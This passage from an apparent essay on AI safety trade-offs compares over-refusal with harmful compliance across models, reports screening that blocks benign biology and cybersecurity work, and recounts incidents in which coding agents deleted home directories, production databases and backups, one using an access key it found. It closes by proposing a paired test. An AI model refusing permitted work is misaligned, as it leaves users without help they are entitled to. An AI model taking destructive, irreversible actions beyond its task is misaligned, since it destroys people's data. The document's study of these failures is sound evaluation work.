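Over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models (r = −0.032). A developer who reduces one may still raise the other. The models differ in ability and training, so they probably lie on different trade-off curves, and comparing them can hide the trade-off along each curve.

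Comparisons of training methods show a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that more aggressive ways of transferring safety behavior to a model made it refuse more malicious prompts but also more harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared training methods on 500 harmless requests and a standard set of harmful ones. Of the existing methods, R2D produced high refusal rates on harmful requests but often caused many more needless refusals, while SafeChain reduced needless refusals but gave little protection. The paper's own method balanced the two better than either, though it still caused some needless refusals.

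Results for recent commercial models are mixed. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.06 percent of harmless requests, compared with 0.71 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but gave harmful responses to 2.16 percent of harmful requests, compared with 0.73 percent. Nearly all of that increase came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, so it looks more like a gap in one subject than a general loss of caution. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both errors compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the trade-off can be avoided.

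Separate programs that screen requests can also be too cautious. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 handed about 8 percent of the tasks in one set of tests to a weaker model. Another tester recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent but still barred work in areas such as virology. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model acknowledges that the screening will still block some benign uses.

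### Coding agents that delete data

Over-refusal tests mostly concern harm a user might do with an answer. Coding agents are closer to the example of the robot and its switch, because they can do permanent damage themselves.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files or leaked secrets. Agents deleted data in 39 percent of them, and 42 percent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the losses were at least partly permanent, which makes those cases traps in the strict sense. But people are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, and nobody counted the tasks that went well, so these figures don't show how often agents fail.

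In July 2026, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reportedly deleted most of the files in investor Matt Shumer's home directory during a cleanup task (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, said most such deletions happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what it can change (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the agent tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary one and deleted the real one by mistake. A software developer who lost a production database that month wrote that this had never happened with any other model (it-daily, *Directory Change Triggered Failure*), so the developer had no warning from using earlier models.

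In another case, which resembles a paired test, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed its database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that backups restored only part of the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent had found an access key in the code and also deleted the backups.

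These incidents don't show that the models gave catastrophe too little weight, because a model might treat the loss of a home directory as a disaster and still mistype the command. But a cautious agent would allow for its own mistakes, for example by listing the files before deleting them.

Developers have reduced destructive actions in their own tests. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt such actions when users edited files during a task. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and it rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. *Overview*, from the same online summary as *Section 8*, gives a rate of destructive actions of 0.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, down from 25 percent two generations earlier. It also reports Anthropic's argument that a more capable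 model does more damage when it misbehaves. A 31-fold increase in the average damage would cancel the improvement.

In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9 percent for Sol to 0.0 percent for Astra. With the default instructions on when to ask for approval, Sol also scored 0.0 percent, although it had deleted users' files in July under other conditions. An agent that did no work would also get a perfect score, because the scores count only harmful outcomes, so they don't measure whether the models became too cautious about deleting files.

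A paired test could measure both recklessness and paralysis. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses requests that are harmless but vague, such as "prepare the directory for a clean run". A tester could give this instruction in two similar folders, one containing only files that a program can regenerate and the other also containing the only copy of a customer's records. A note in each folder could explain where its files came from, so that the agent can safely tell the folders apart. The tester would count unfinished cleanups and needless questions in the first folder, and lost records in the second. Because agents often do harm outside their project, the tester should check the whole disk. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* gives each agent 200 file-management tasks. If an agent lost no records in that many runs in the second folder, its true rate of loss could still be as high as 1.5 percent.
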